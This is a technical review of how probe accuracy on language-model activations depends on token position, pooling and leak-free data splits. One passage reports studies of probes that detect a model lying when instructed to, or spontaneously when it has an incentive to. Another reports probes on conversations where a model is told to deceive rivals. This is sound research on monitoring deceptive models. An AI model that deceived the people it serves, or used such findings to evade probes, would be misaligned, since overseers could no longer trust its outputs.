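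The strength of the weight penalty used in training also affected how well a probe worked when the instruction was reworded. With a very strong penalty, a logistic probe had an AUROC of 0.82 on the original Yes/No instruction and 0.80 on one where "B" meant correct and "A" meant incorrect. With a penalty a million times weaker, the AUROCs were 0.79 and 0.62. Testing only on the original instruction would have shown little of this difference.

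### Training on one token and reading another

Sadeghi and Becker compare three pooling rules on the same texts, which are answers to trivia-style questions, labelled true or false, and positive or negative Yelp reviews. The first method computes a direction from last-token activations and applies it to the last token. The second applies the same direction to every token and keeps the highest score. The third averages each text's activations and computes a new direction from the averages. Sadeghi and Becker tune the penalty strength separately for each method on one set of held-out texts, then compare the methods on another.

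| Concept | Model | AUROC, last token | Change with maximum | Change with mean, refitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truthfulness | Llama-3.1-8B | 0.957 | −0.051 | −0.016 |
| Truthfulness | Qwen3.5-9B | 0.957 | −0.092 | −0.007 |
| Truthfulness | Gemma-3-12B | 0.969 | −0.101 | −0.013 |
| Sentiment | Llama-3.1-8B | 0.983 | −0.043 | +0.006 |
| Sentiment | Qwen3.5-9B | 0.968 | −0.078 | +0.015 |
| Sentiment | Gemma-3-12B | 0.982 | −0.054 | +0.009 |

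After correction for multiple comparisons, all six losses with the maximum were significant, as were the mean's losses on truthfulness in Llama and Gemma. None of the mean's gains on sentiment were significant. Sadeghi and Becker suggest that averaging doesn't hurt on sentiment because sentiment is spread over the whole review.

The losses from taking the maximum score show that a probe trained on the last token transfers poorly to other positions, not that training on every token would do worse. For example, if the last token scores 1 on average in true answers and −1 in false ones, but a comma in the middle of every answer scores 5, the maximum is almost always 5, whatever the label. A probe trained on the commas as well could have learned to ignore them.

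The maximum also differs from the last-token method in both the positions it reads and how it combines them. Averaging the token scores along the last-token direction would show how much of the loss comes from the positions alone.

Jang and colleagues isolated the effect of position more directly by reading a single token at each of three points in the same prompt. They either computed a new direction at each point or reused the direction from the first.

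| Point in the prompt | AUROC, new direction | AUROC, first direction kept |
|---|---|---|
| End of the proposed answer | 0.741 | 0.741 |
| After the question whether it is correct | 0.812 | 0.703 |
| Just before the model's reply | 0.818 | 0.730 |

The new directions show that information about correctness becomes easier to detect once the model reads the question, but along a different direction from the first. This is why the model seems to lose that information when only the first direction is used.

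Reading a different token can even move accuracy from above chance to below it. *A Bag of Concepts?* (2026) trained probes to tell apart the two roles in pairs such as doctor and nurse or teacher and student, then tested them on a pair left out of training, such as driver and passenger. Accuracy was between 59% and 64% at the token that names the person, but 28% at the final token of the sentence (chance is 50%). Anyone who tested only the final token might conclude that the model has no general representation of these roles.

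A probe doesn't always do worse when it reads a different position from the one it was trained on. Luikham (2026), in *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception*, trained probes on activations from Llama-3.1-70B when the model was instructed to be honest or deceptive, then tested them on scenarios where it had a reason to lie but no instruction to. The best probe was trained on the last token of the prompt and tested on the tokens of the response, and had an AUROC of 0.918 at layer 35.

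Probes detected uninstructed deception poorly from the last prompt token. Even a probe trained at that token on such scenarios reached only 0.604, plausibly because an explicit instruction settles whether the model will lie by the end of the prompt, while an incentive does not. The successful transfer also depended on the layer. In one run, the probe's accuracy was exactly 50% at layers 20 and 25 and 87% at layer 35.

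### Keeping a probe fixed or training it again

A fixed probe can miss information that has moved to another direction, as it did for Jang and colleagues. Training a new probe for each condition avoids this, but the retraining can itself make scores differ between conditions. Jayabahu tested 14 versions of the instruction to deceive rivals on Llama-3.1-8B and trained a separate probe on the ally conversations for each version. The AUROC for the true bit on rival conversations ranged from 0.080 to 1.000. A single probe, trained on the ally conversations from one further version, scored between 0.875 and 1.000 on all 14.

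For one instruction, the new probe scored 0.080 and the fixed probe 0.986 on the same rival conversations, although both had classified held-out ally conversations perfectly. The activations were identical, so the entire gap came from the different directions that training happened to find. Part of the gap between the two pooling rules in the fixed-sentence experiment could have the same cause.

Elsewhere in Jayabahu's study, fixed probes failed when the model had to work out the bit by comparing two numbers instead of reading it in the prompt. In one model, a fixed probe fell to 0.282, while new probes reached 1.000. Testing both kinds of probe on the same texts shows whether only the fixed probe's direction has stopped working or whether no direction works.

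A probe's AUROC is hard to interpret without knowing which tokens it was trained on and which it read in the test. "Mean-pooled deception probe" is too vague. A sufficient description of the tokens would be "trained on single reply tokens, excluding the last five; tested by averaging the scores of all answer tokens, excluding the written reasoning." The description should also say whether the direction was refitted for the test condition and whether the vectors were rescaled.

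Token positions should be named by their role in the text, such as "last word of the answer" or "last token before the reply". Jayabahu points out that counting back from the end isn't enough, because the marker that opens the assistant's turn takes up several tokens in Llama and fewer in Gemma. The third token from the end of a prompt can therefore be a different kind of token in each model, and this alone may explain a difference between the models' scores.

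## Data splits that ignore grouping

Two probes that use the same layer, tokens and pooling rule can get very different scores if the researchers split the data differently. Tokens from one text resemble each other, and so do paraphrases, answers to the same question and sentences built from one template. If related examples fall on both sides of the split, a probe can score well on the test set just by matching each example to similar ones in the training set.

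### Fifty texts with random labels

Suppose a researcher has 50 texts of 100 tokens each and labels 25 of them positive at random, so there is nothing to learn. Every token inherits its text's label, which gives a per-token probe 5,000 rows. If the researcher puts a random fifth of the rows in the test set, each text has about 80 tokens in the training set and 20 in the test set.

Activations from the same text share some of their noise. Suppose each activation has 1,000 entries, each with a variance of 1, of which 0.1 is shared across the text and 0.9 is specific to the token. Let w be the difference between the class averages of the training tokens. Each positive text makes up 1/25 of the positive average, so w points slightly towards every positive text and slightly away from every negative one. Test tokens then score about 4 on average if they come from positive texts and about −4 if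 they come from negative texts, with a standard deviation of 3, which gives an AUROC of 0.97.

Holding out whole texts removes the effect. If 40 texts are in the training set and the other 10 in the test set, w has no connection to the test texts, so the AUROC is 0.5 on average.

The leak is largest when there are few texts and each activation has many entries, as is often the case in probing studies. With 50 texts and 8,192 entries per activation, the random split gives an AUROC of almost exactly 1. With 5,000 texts instead of 50, each text makes up only 1/2,500 of its class average, and the random split gives an AUROC of 0.58.

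The 5,000 tokens also contain only 50 independent labels. With 10 texts held out, the AUROC of this useless probe has a standard deviation of about 0.06 across random labellings. A calculation that treats the 1,000 test tokens as independent gives 0.018, which makes an AUROC of 0.6 seem more than five standard deviations above chance when it is less than two.

*Probe-Geometry Alignment* reports an extreme case from real models. A probe trained to separate one memorised passage from one control passage had an accuracy of 1.000 in every model tested, because it told the passages apart by their tokens and learned nothing about memorisation. The study therefore trains the probe on all source texts but one and tests it on variants of the one left out.

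Leakage between tokens does less harm when the label changes within a text, because identifying the text then reveals little about the label. *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (2026) trained per-token probes on long sequences generated by a random process with hidden states. At each position, the probe estimated how likely each hidden state was, given the sequence so far. The median explained variance (R²) was 0.986 when training positions were scattered at random among the test positions, 0.970 when the probe was trained on only the first fifth of the positions, and 0.976 when it was tested on a different sequence. For one process, R² fell steadily as a parameter of the process rose, but this trend appeared only under the two stricter splits.

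Medical researchers met the same problem earlier, in datasets with several recordings from each patient. In *The need to approximate the use-case in clinical machine learning*, Saeb and colleagues (2017) compared splits by recording with splits by patient and found that splitting by recording greatly overstated how well a model would do on new patients. Kapoor and Narayanan (2023) documented leakage across many sciences in *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science*.

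### Pooling removes only one kind of leak

A pooled probe has one row per text, so splitting the rows at random keeps each text on one side of the split. The table compares the pooled probe with the per-token probe, still using random labels. In the table's last two rows, each text also has a partner, such as a paraphrase, that shares four fifths of the text's deviation.

| Rows | AUROC, random split of rows | AUROC, whole groups held out |
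|---|---|---|
| 5,000 tokens from 50 texts | 0.97 | 0.50 |
| 50 averages, one per text | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 100 averages, partners with the same label | 0.96 | 0.50 |
| 100 averages, partners with opposite labels | 0.02 | 0.50 |

The first two rows show why a random split of rows is unfair for comparing per-token and pooled probes. The per-token probe scores 0.47 higher, although neither probe has learned anything. In a real comparison, the texts would also contain some signal, and the score alone would not show how much of the lead came from leakage.

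The third row shows that pooling doesn't prevent leakage when related texts, commonly answers to the same question, fall on both sides of the split. *LLM Hallucination Detection via Low-rank Multilinear Decomposition* (2026) had two language models answer each question ten times, and compared detectors that judge whether an answer is correct. If each answer independently has a 75% chance of going into training, the chance that all ten land on the same side of the split is 0.75¹⁰ + 0.25¹⁰, or about 5.6%. In practice, between 92.6% and 95.7% of the eligible questions had answers on both sides.

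The paper compares the same detectors trained under each split. One, HARP, applies a small neural network to every token and keeps the highest score. The paper's own detector, LOTUS, summarises the activations over all the tokens of an answer, then applies a random forest (a large set of decision trees). The table shows how many AUROC points (hundredths) each detector gained when the data was split by answer instead of by question.

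| Dataset | Qwen2.5-7B, HARP | Qwen2.5-7B, LOTUS | Llama-3.1-8B, HARP | Llama-3.1-8B, LOTUS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NQ-Open | 13.30 | 11.85 | 6.00 | 6.60 |
| TruthfulQA | 7.62 | 6.20 | 5.26 | 5.22 |
| TriviaQA | 3.75 | 2.36 | 5.54 | 4.79 |
| TyDiQA-GP | 11.85 | 6.86 | 10.66 | 7.58 |

Every score rose, and the token-scoring detector gained more in seven of the eight comparisons. On TyDiQA-GP with Qwen, splitting by answer cut LOTUS's lead from 8 points to 3. The difference in gains may not come from pooling, because the detectors also use different layers and classifiers. Neither detector is a linear probe. Both splits keep each answer whole, so these figures don't include any effect of leakage between tokens of the same answer.

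Even when the data are split by question, a detector can get a good AUROC by giving high scores to all answers to hard questions. The paper therefore also reports a within-question AUROC, which compares correct answers only with incorrect answers to the same question. A detector that gives all ten answers to a question the same score gets 0.5 on this measure. On TruthfulQA with Qwen, HARP's AUROC fell from 0.775 to 0.678 and LOTUS's from 0.878 to 0.821, so both were partly detecting how hard the question was.

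### Partners with opposite labels

The AUROC of 0.02 in the earlier table comes from the same matching process. Many probing datasets consist of pairs that differ in one detail and carry opposite labels. If the positive example of a pair is in the training set, w points slightly towards everything in that example, including what it shares with its negative partner. If the partner is in the test set, it then gets a high score despite its negative label.

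Pairs that are wholly in the training set do not offset this, because their shared parts enter w once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign and cancel. The shared material left in w comes from pairs that the split separated, whose other halves are in the test set.

A below-chance score on new data from the same source as the training data therefore suggests a problem with the split. In the deception experiments described earlier, scores below 0.5 came from applying a probe to a different kind of text, where the meaning of its direction may have reversed. Splitting by pair helps distinguish these two causes, because it removes a reversal caused by leakage but not one caused by a change in the data.

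The effect is clearest when exact duplicates have conflicting labels. *Fifty-Two Shades of Pig* (2026) audited a widely used archive of time-series datasets and scored test items that also appear in the training set separately from the rest. In the PEMS-SF dataset, a standard classifier correctly labeled all of the repeated items and 68.1% of the others. In the Strawberry dataset, it correctly labeled 98.6% of the other items but none of the repeated ones, because some repeated series have conflicting labels.

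### A preference probe that was too good and one that was too bad

*Reading Human Preference from Looped Transformer Internal States* (Kirin, 2026) corrects two such errors in an earlier version of the same study. The data are pairs of conversations that differ only in the final reply, each labeled with the reply a person preferred. The model, Ouro-2.6B-Thinking, runs the same 48 layers four times for each token. Kirin averaged the activations over the tokens of each conversation and trained linear probes on the averages.

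One probe received the difference Δ between the average activations for the preferred and the rejected reply. The earlier version entered each pair twice, as +Δ and as −Δ with the opposite label, and split these rows at random. The probe has no constant term, so its score for −Δ is the negative of its score for +Δ. If it classified a training row correctly and that row's mirror image was in the test set, it classified the mirror image correctly too. This probe reached 84.5%, while a probe of the same design reached 61.5% when Kirin split the data by pair.

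The other probe labelled each reply separately as preferred or rejected. In the earlier version, 74% of the test replies had their partner in the training set, with nearly the same conversation and the opposite label. The probe labelled 21.75% of the test replies correctly. If it was at chance on the 26% without a partner in training, it was right on only about 12% of the rest. When the data was split by pair, it labelled 54.9% of replies correctly.

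The leaks had pushed the two probes' scores in opposite directions, and the earlier version had interpreted the 63-point gap between them as evidence that the model stores preference as a comparison between replies. When Kirin used both corrected probes to rank the same pairs, they reached 61.5% and 60.8%, a difference not statistically distinguishable from zero. The original interpretation is also doubtful because w·(x₁ − x₂) equals w·x₁ − w·x₂, so a linear probe on the difference computes the same kind of score as a linear probe on single replies.

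The new figures reflect other changes besides the split. The earlier 84.5% came from 1,000 examples, while the corrected probes trained on 32,000 pairs. An intermediate correction gave 56.5%, which was too low because it cut long conversations off after 384 tokens. The two inputs were then identical in 8.1% of the test pairs, mostly because the cut had removed the part where the replies differed, and the scoring rule counted each tie as an error. A pooled probe on matched pairs needs a check that the average still includes the tokens that differ.

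### The same error in a last-token probe

Yen (2026), in *Decomposition-Induced Context-Memory Conflict*, found the same reversal in a probe that read only the final token of each of 852 prompts. The probe was meant to detect a conflict between a passage and what Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct had learned in training. Its training data came from NQ-Swap, where each question appears twice, once with the original passage and once with a passage in which another name or date replaces the answer.

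At layer 8, accuracy was 0.244 with a random split by row and 0.56 with a split that kept both versions of each example together. At the best layer, accuracy was about 0.88.

Comparing these layers suggests why a leaky split is a poor way to choose one. At layer 8, the conflict is barely readable, so the resemblance between partners dominates the score, but at layers where the conflict is easy to read, it can outweigh that resemblance. Leakage therefore distorts some layers' scores more than others and can change their ranking. In this study, it seems not to have harmed the choice, since the row-level split had selected layer 20, which reached 0.88 when Yen kept the pairs together.

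### Duplicate averages

Mean pooling can produce duplicates when a dataset contains the same short or templated response several times, because the model computes the same activations each time and their averages are identical.

Zolfaghari (2026) found this problem in a control experiment for *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses*. The main experiment trained two copies of each of five models, one on correct answers and one on incorrect ones, and used mean-pooled probes to tell their activations apart. The control trained two more copies on random data unrelated to honesty. A probe should have found little difference between these copies, but its AUROC was close to 1. Some of the averaged vectors were bit-for-bit identical, and ordinary cross-validation had put copies of them in both the training and test folds.

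Zolfaghari then kept each cluster of duplicates in one fold. The control's AUROC was still between about 0.99 and 1.00 from layer 1 onwards, so the duplicates were a real leak but cannot have been the main reason for the high scores. This result suggests that fine-tuning on any data leaves a trace that a probe can detect. In the main experiment, grouping by question lowered the AUROC by at most 0.0192, and by less than 0.007 in most models.

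### When grouping changes almost nothing

Splitting by row doesn't always give a misleading score. In *The Knowing-Saying Gap*, Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk (2026) trained probes to detect an error planted in an earlier step of an arithmetic problem. Their dataset has 500 base problems, each in a clean version and in versions with an error. They compared ordinary cross-validation with folds that kept all versions of a problem together, using last-token or mean-pooled activations, whichever worked better for each model. Across five model variants, the AUROC was 0.991 to 0.997 with ordinary folds and 0.992 to 0.998 with grouped folds, and no model's score changed by more than 0.003.

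Scores this close to 1 leave no room for inflation. Leakage should also lower the score here, because a problem's clean and corrupted versions have opposite labels. Grouping raised the AUROC slightly in four of the five cases, but by no more than the AUROC varied between folds. The signal was evidently strong enough to outweigh the similarity between versions.

However, Goel and colleagues generated the 500 problems from only 12 template functions, so problems with the same structure remained on both sides of the grouped split. They partly addressed this by training on four of the five kinds of error and testing on the fifth. The AUROC stayed above 0.91 whichever kind they held out.

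Two other studies also found little effect. In *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (2026), only 5 of 400 texts were repeats, and keeping copies on the same side of the split moved a score from 0.994 to 0.993. *Grounding Probes* (2026) used 2,514 source passages, each with answers from six models, and measured how leaving one model's answers out of training affected the AUROC on that model. The average change was +0.002 to +0.004 when training included the other five models' answers about the test passages, and −0.003 when a split by passage removed them.

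How much leakage inflates accuracy also depends on the classifier. *Spend Classification Without Leakage* (2026) sorted descriptions of purchases into categories and compared splits that allowed identical descriptions in both the training and test sets with splits that did not. For classifiers that learn from words, leakage added between 0.8 and 8.6 points of accuracy. On one dataset, it added 8.6 points for a method that copied the label of the most similar training item and 3.4 for a fine-tuned language model. No standard correction could therefore recover the accuracy without leakage, so measuring it requires rerunning the probe with a grouped split.

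### Defining the groups

The right group to split by depends on how the data was made. If a researcher wrote 100 scenarios and had a model rephrase each one ten times, the group is the scenario. If one passage has several questions and each question has several answers, the group is the passage, because splitting by question would put the same passage on both sides. *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* (2026) never splits by row when rows share a source. It assigns each source to a side by a fixed calculation on the source's identifier, so adding data later doesn't move old examples to the other side.

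A plausible choice of group can still be the wrong one. *KinyaMed* (2026) describes a text dataset that was split by "family" of examples, so no family appeared in both the training and test sets. No test text appeared word for word in the training set either. Yet all 114,321 test rows used a phrase that also occurred in training, and the phrase determined the label. The dataset's records listed this overlap from the start, but nobody had read that entry.

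Kirin recommends counting the groups that cross the split and requiring the count to be zero. This catches programming errors but not a wrong definition of the group, as KinyaMed's families show. A second check is to separate the test rows by whether they have a relative in the training set, as the time-series audit did. A large difference in accuracy between the two sets suggests leakage.

Finding near-duplicates requires comparing the texts themselves. In *GATE AI*, Goehausen and Sousa (2026) evaluated a detector of malicious prompts on 12,111 examples from 16 public datasets. They measured the similarity of a pair as the number of distinct five-character sequences the texts share divided by the number that occur in either (the Jaccard similarity). They grouped texts with a similarity of at least about 0.8, grouped parts of the same prompt, and merged groups that shared a member, so if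 A resembles B and B resembles C, all three stay together.

Deduplication with a similarity threshold will miss some near-duplicates. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026), a collection of Polish texts from before 1918, removed near-duplicates and then held out 1% of the documents. Of these 2,944 documents, 51 still had at least 90% of their five-word sequences somewhere in the training set. They included copies of the same newspaper issue with a Jaccard similarity of about 0.75, just below the threshold. The team moved overlapping documents back to the training set and repeated the check until none remained, which removed 180 documents from the held-out set.

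Measuring how much of a test text occurs in training also catches short texts inside long ones. If all 100 sequences of a short text occur in a longer text with 1,000 sequences, the Jaccard similarity is only 0.1, but the overlap as a share of the short text is 100%. For pooled probes, comparing the averaged vectors as well takes little extra work and would catch duplicates like Zolfaghari's.

Merging groups can leave too few for a usable split. If every example comes from one template, they all belong to one group. The researcher can still test whether the probe works on new fillings of that template, but has no evidence about other wordings.

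### Keeping the classes balanced

Whole groups are harder to divide evenly than single rows, and an uneven division can lower the score. Suppose that 25 of 50 texts are positive and a researcher holds out one text at a time. When the held-out text is positive, the training set has 24 positive texts and 25 negative ones, so a classifier that ignores the activations and picks the more common class predicts "negative". It makes the opposite mistake when the held-out text is negative, so its accuracy is 0% even though there is no leak.

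Stratified grouped cross-validation keeps each group in one fold and keeps class proportions as similar as possible across folds. Goehausen and Sousa switched to it because class proportions had differed across their earlier grouped folds. The gap between their row-level and grouped scores had therefore reflected both leakage and class imbalance.

Repeating cross-validation with different folds shows how much the score depends on the split, but only if the folds actually change. *Quantifying Methodological Inflation in Clinical Machine Learning* (2026) found that shuffling the rows before using scikit-learn's GroupKFold doesn't change the folds, because GroupKFold assigns groups to folds by size. Ten shuffles of a set of voice recordings gave ten identical splits, while StratifiedGroupKFold with its shuffle option on gave ten different ones.

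Computing a single AUROC from the combined scores of all folds compares scores from different probes. Each fold's probe has its own constant and scale, so a score of 2 from one probe may not mean the same as a score of 2 from another. Computing the AUROC within each fold and averaging the results avoids this problem.

### Choosing the layer and the pooling rule

With 80 layers and seven pooling rules, a researcher can train 560 probes on the same texts. Suppose none of them detects anything and the test set has 25 positive and 25 negative texts. Each AUROC then varies around 0.5 with a standard deviation of about 0.08. If the 560 results were independent, the highest would average about 0.75. Neighbouring layers give similar results, so this average would be lower in practice, but still above chance.

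Nested cross-validation separates the choice from the final test. With five folds of whole texts, the procedure is:

1. Set one fold aside.
2. Within the other four, run a second grouped cross-validation for every combination of layer, pooling rule and penalty, and pick the best.
3. Train that probe on all four folds and score it once on the fold set aside.
4. Repeat for each of the five folds and average the five scores.

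The chosen layer may differ from fold to fold, so the average score describes the whole procedure, including the choice of layer. If the choice varies widely between folds, that suggests the data can't identify a best layer.

*LLM-Based Embeddings for Program Analysis and Optimization* (2026) used vectors from language models to classify small programs. With nested cross-validation, the highest accuracy in any fold was 92.06% for one type of hardware and 88.38% for another. These maximums rose to 95.04% and 92.28% when the study instead reported the score used to pick the best model. The study attributes the increase to leakage, but neither procedure used grouped folds, so some of the increase must come from taking the best of many scores. The study then set up a nested version that holds out one of seven groups of related programs at a time.

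Anything else the researcher computes from the data should also be computed from the training folds only. *Model validation in machine learning* (2026) lists averages, standard deviations and rules for filling in missing values as examples. For a probe, this includes the average activation m that a researcher might subtract before summing.

The guide also recommends shuffling the labels and rerunning the whole procedure, which should bring the score to chance. For grouped data, each group's labels have to be shuffled as a unit. In the example with 50 texts, shuffling all 5,000 token labels individually gives an AUROC of 0.5 even under the leaky split, because a text's training tokens no longer share a label with its test tokens. Shuffling labels between whole texts gives 0.97, which exposes the leak.

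The probes must also be retrained on the shuffled labels. Goehausen and Sousa instead compared their detector's existing predictions with shuffled labels and got an AUROC of 0.51. They took this as evidence against leakage, but fixed predictions have no relation to labels shuffled afterwards, so the AUROC would be close to 0.5 under any split.

### Uncertainty and new topics

The interval around a score should reflect the number of groups, so the resampling used to estimate it should draw whole groups. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026), which tests whether probes can predict correct answers, resamples whole questions instead of single answers because answers to the same question are not independent. For a per-token probe, the resampling would draw whole texts with all their tokens.

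The effect on the interval depends on how many related rows each group has. In the example with random labels, drawing texts instead of tokens makes the interval about three times as wide. In one of Yen's tests, 67 positive examples came from 63 people, so drawing people instead of single examples barely changed the 95% interval for the AUROC (0.866 to 0.939, compared with 0.863 to 0.940).

Splitting the data by text tests whether a probe works on new texts of the same kinds. Testing whether it works on new topics requires holding those topics out of training, just as vocabulary-disjoint splits hold out words. *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026), which probes how models assign responsibility and blame, uses eight types of scenario, such as a company and a laboratory, and holds out one type completely in each of its eight folds.

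Such a test has few groups, however many examples each contains. With eight types of scenario, one unusual type can noticeably move the average, so the result for each type is worth reporting too. Holding out topics also doesn't remove differences that run through the whole dataset. If every positive text comes from one website and every negative text from another, a probe can learn the websites' formatting and still do well on held-out topics. *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* treats such differences as a separate problem from leakage. In one of its datasets, the AUROC of a probe on captions fell from 0.996 to 0.730 after the study made the presentation of the two classes uniform.
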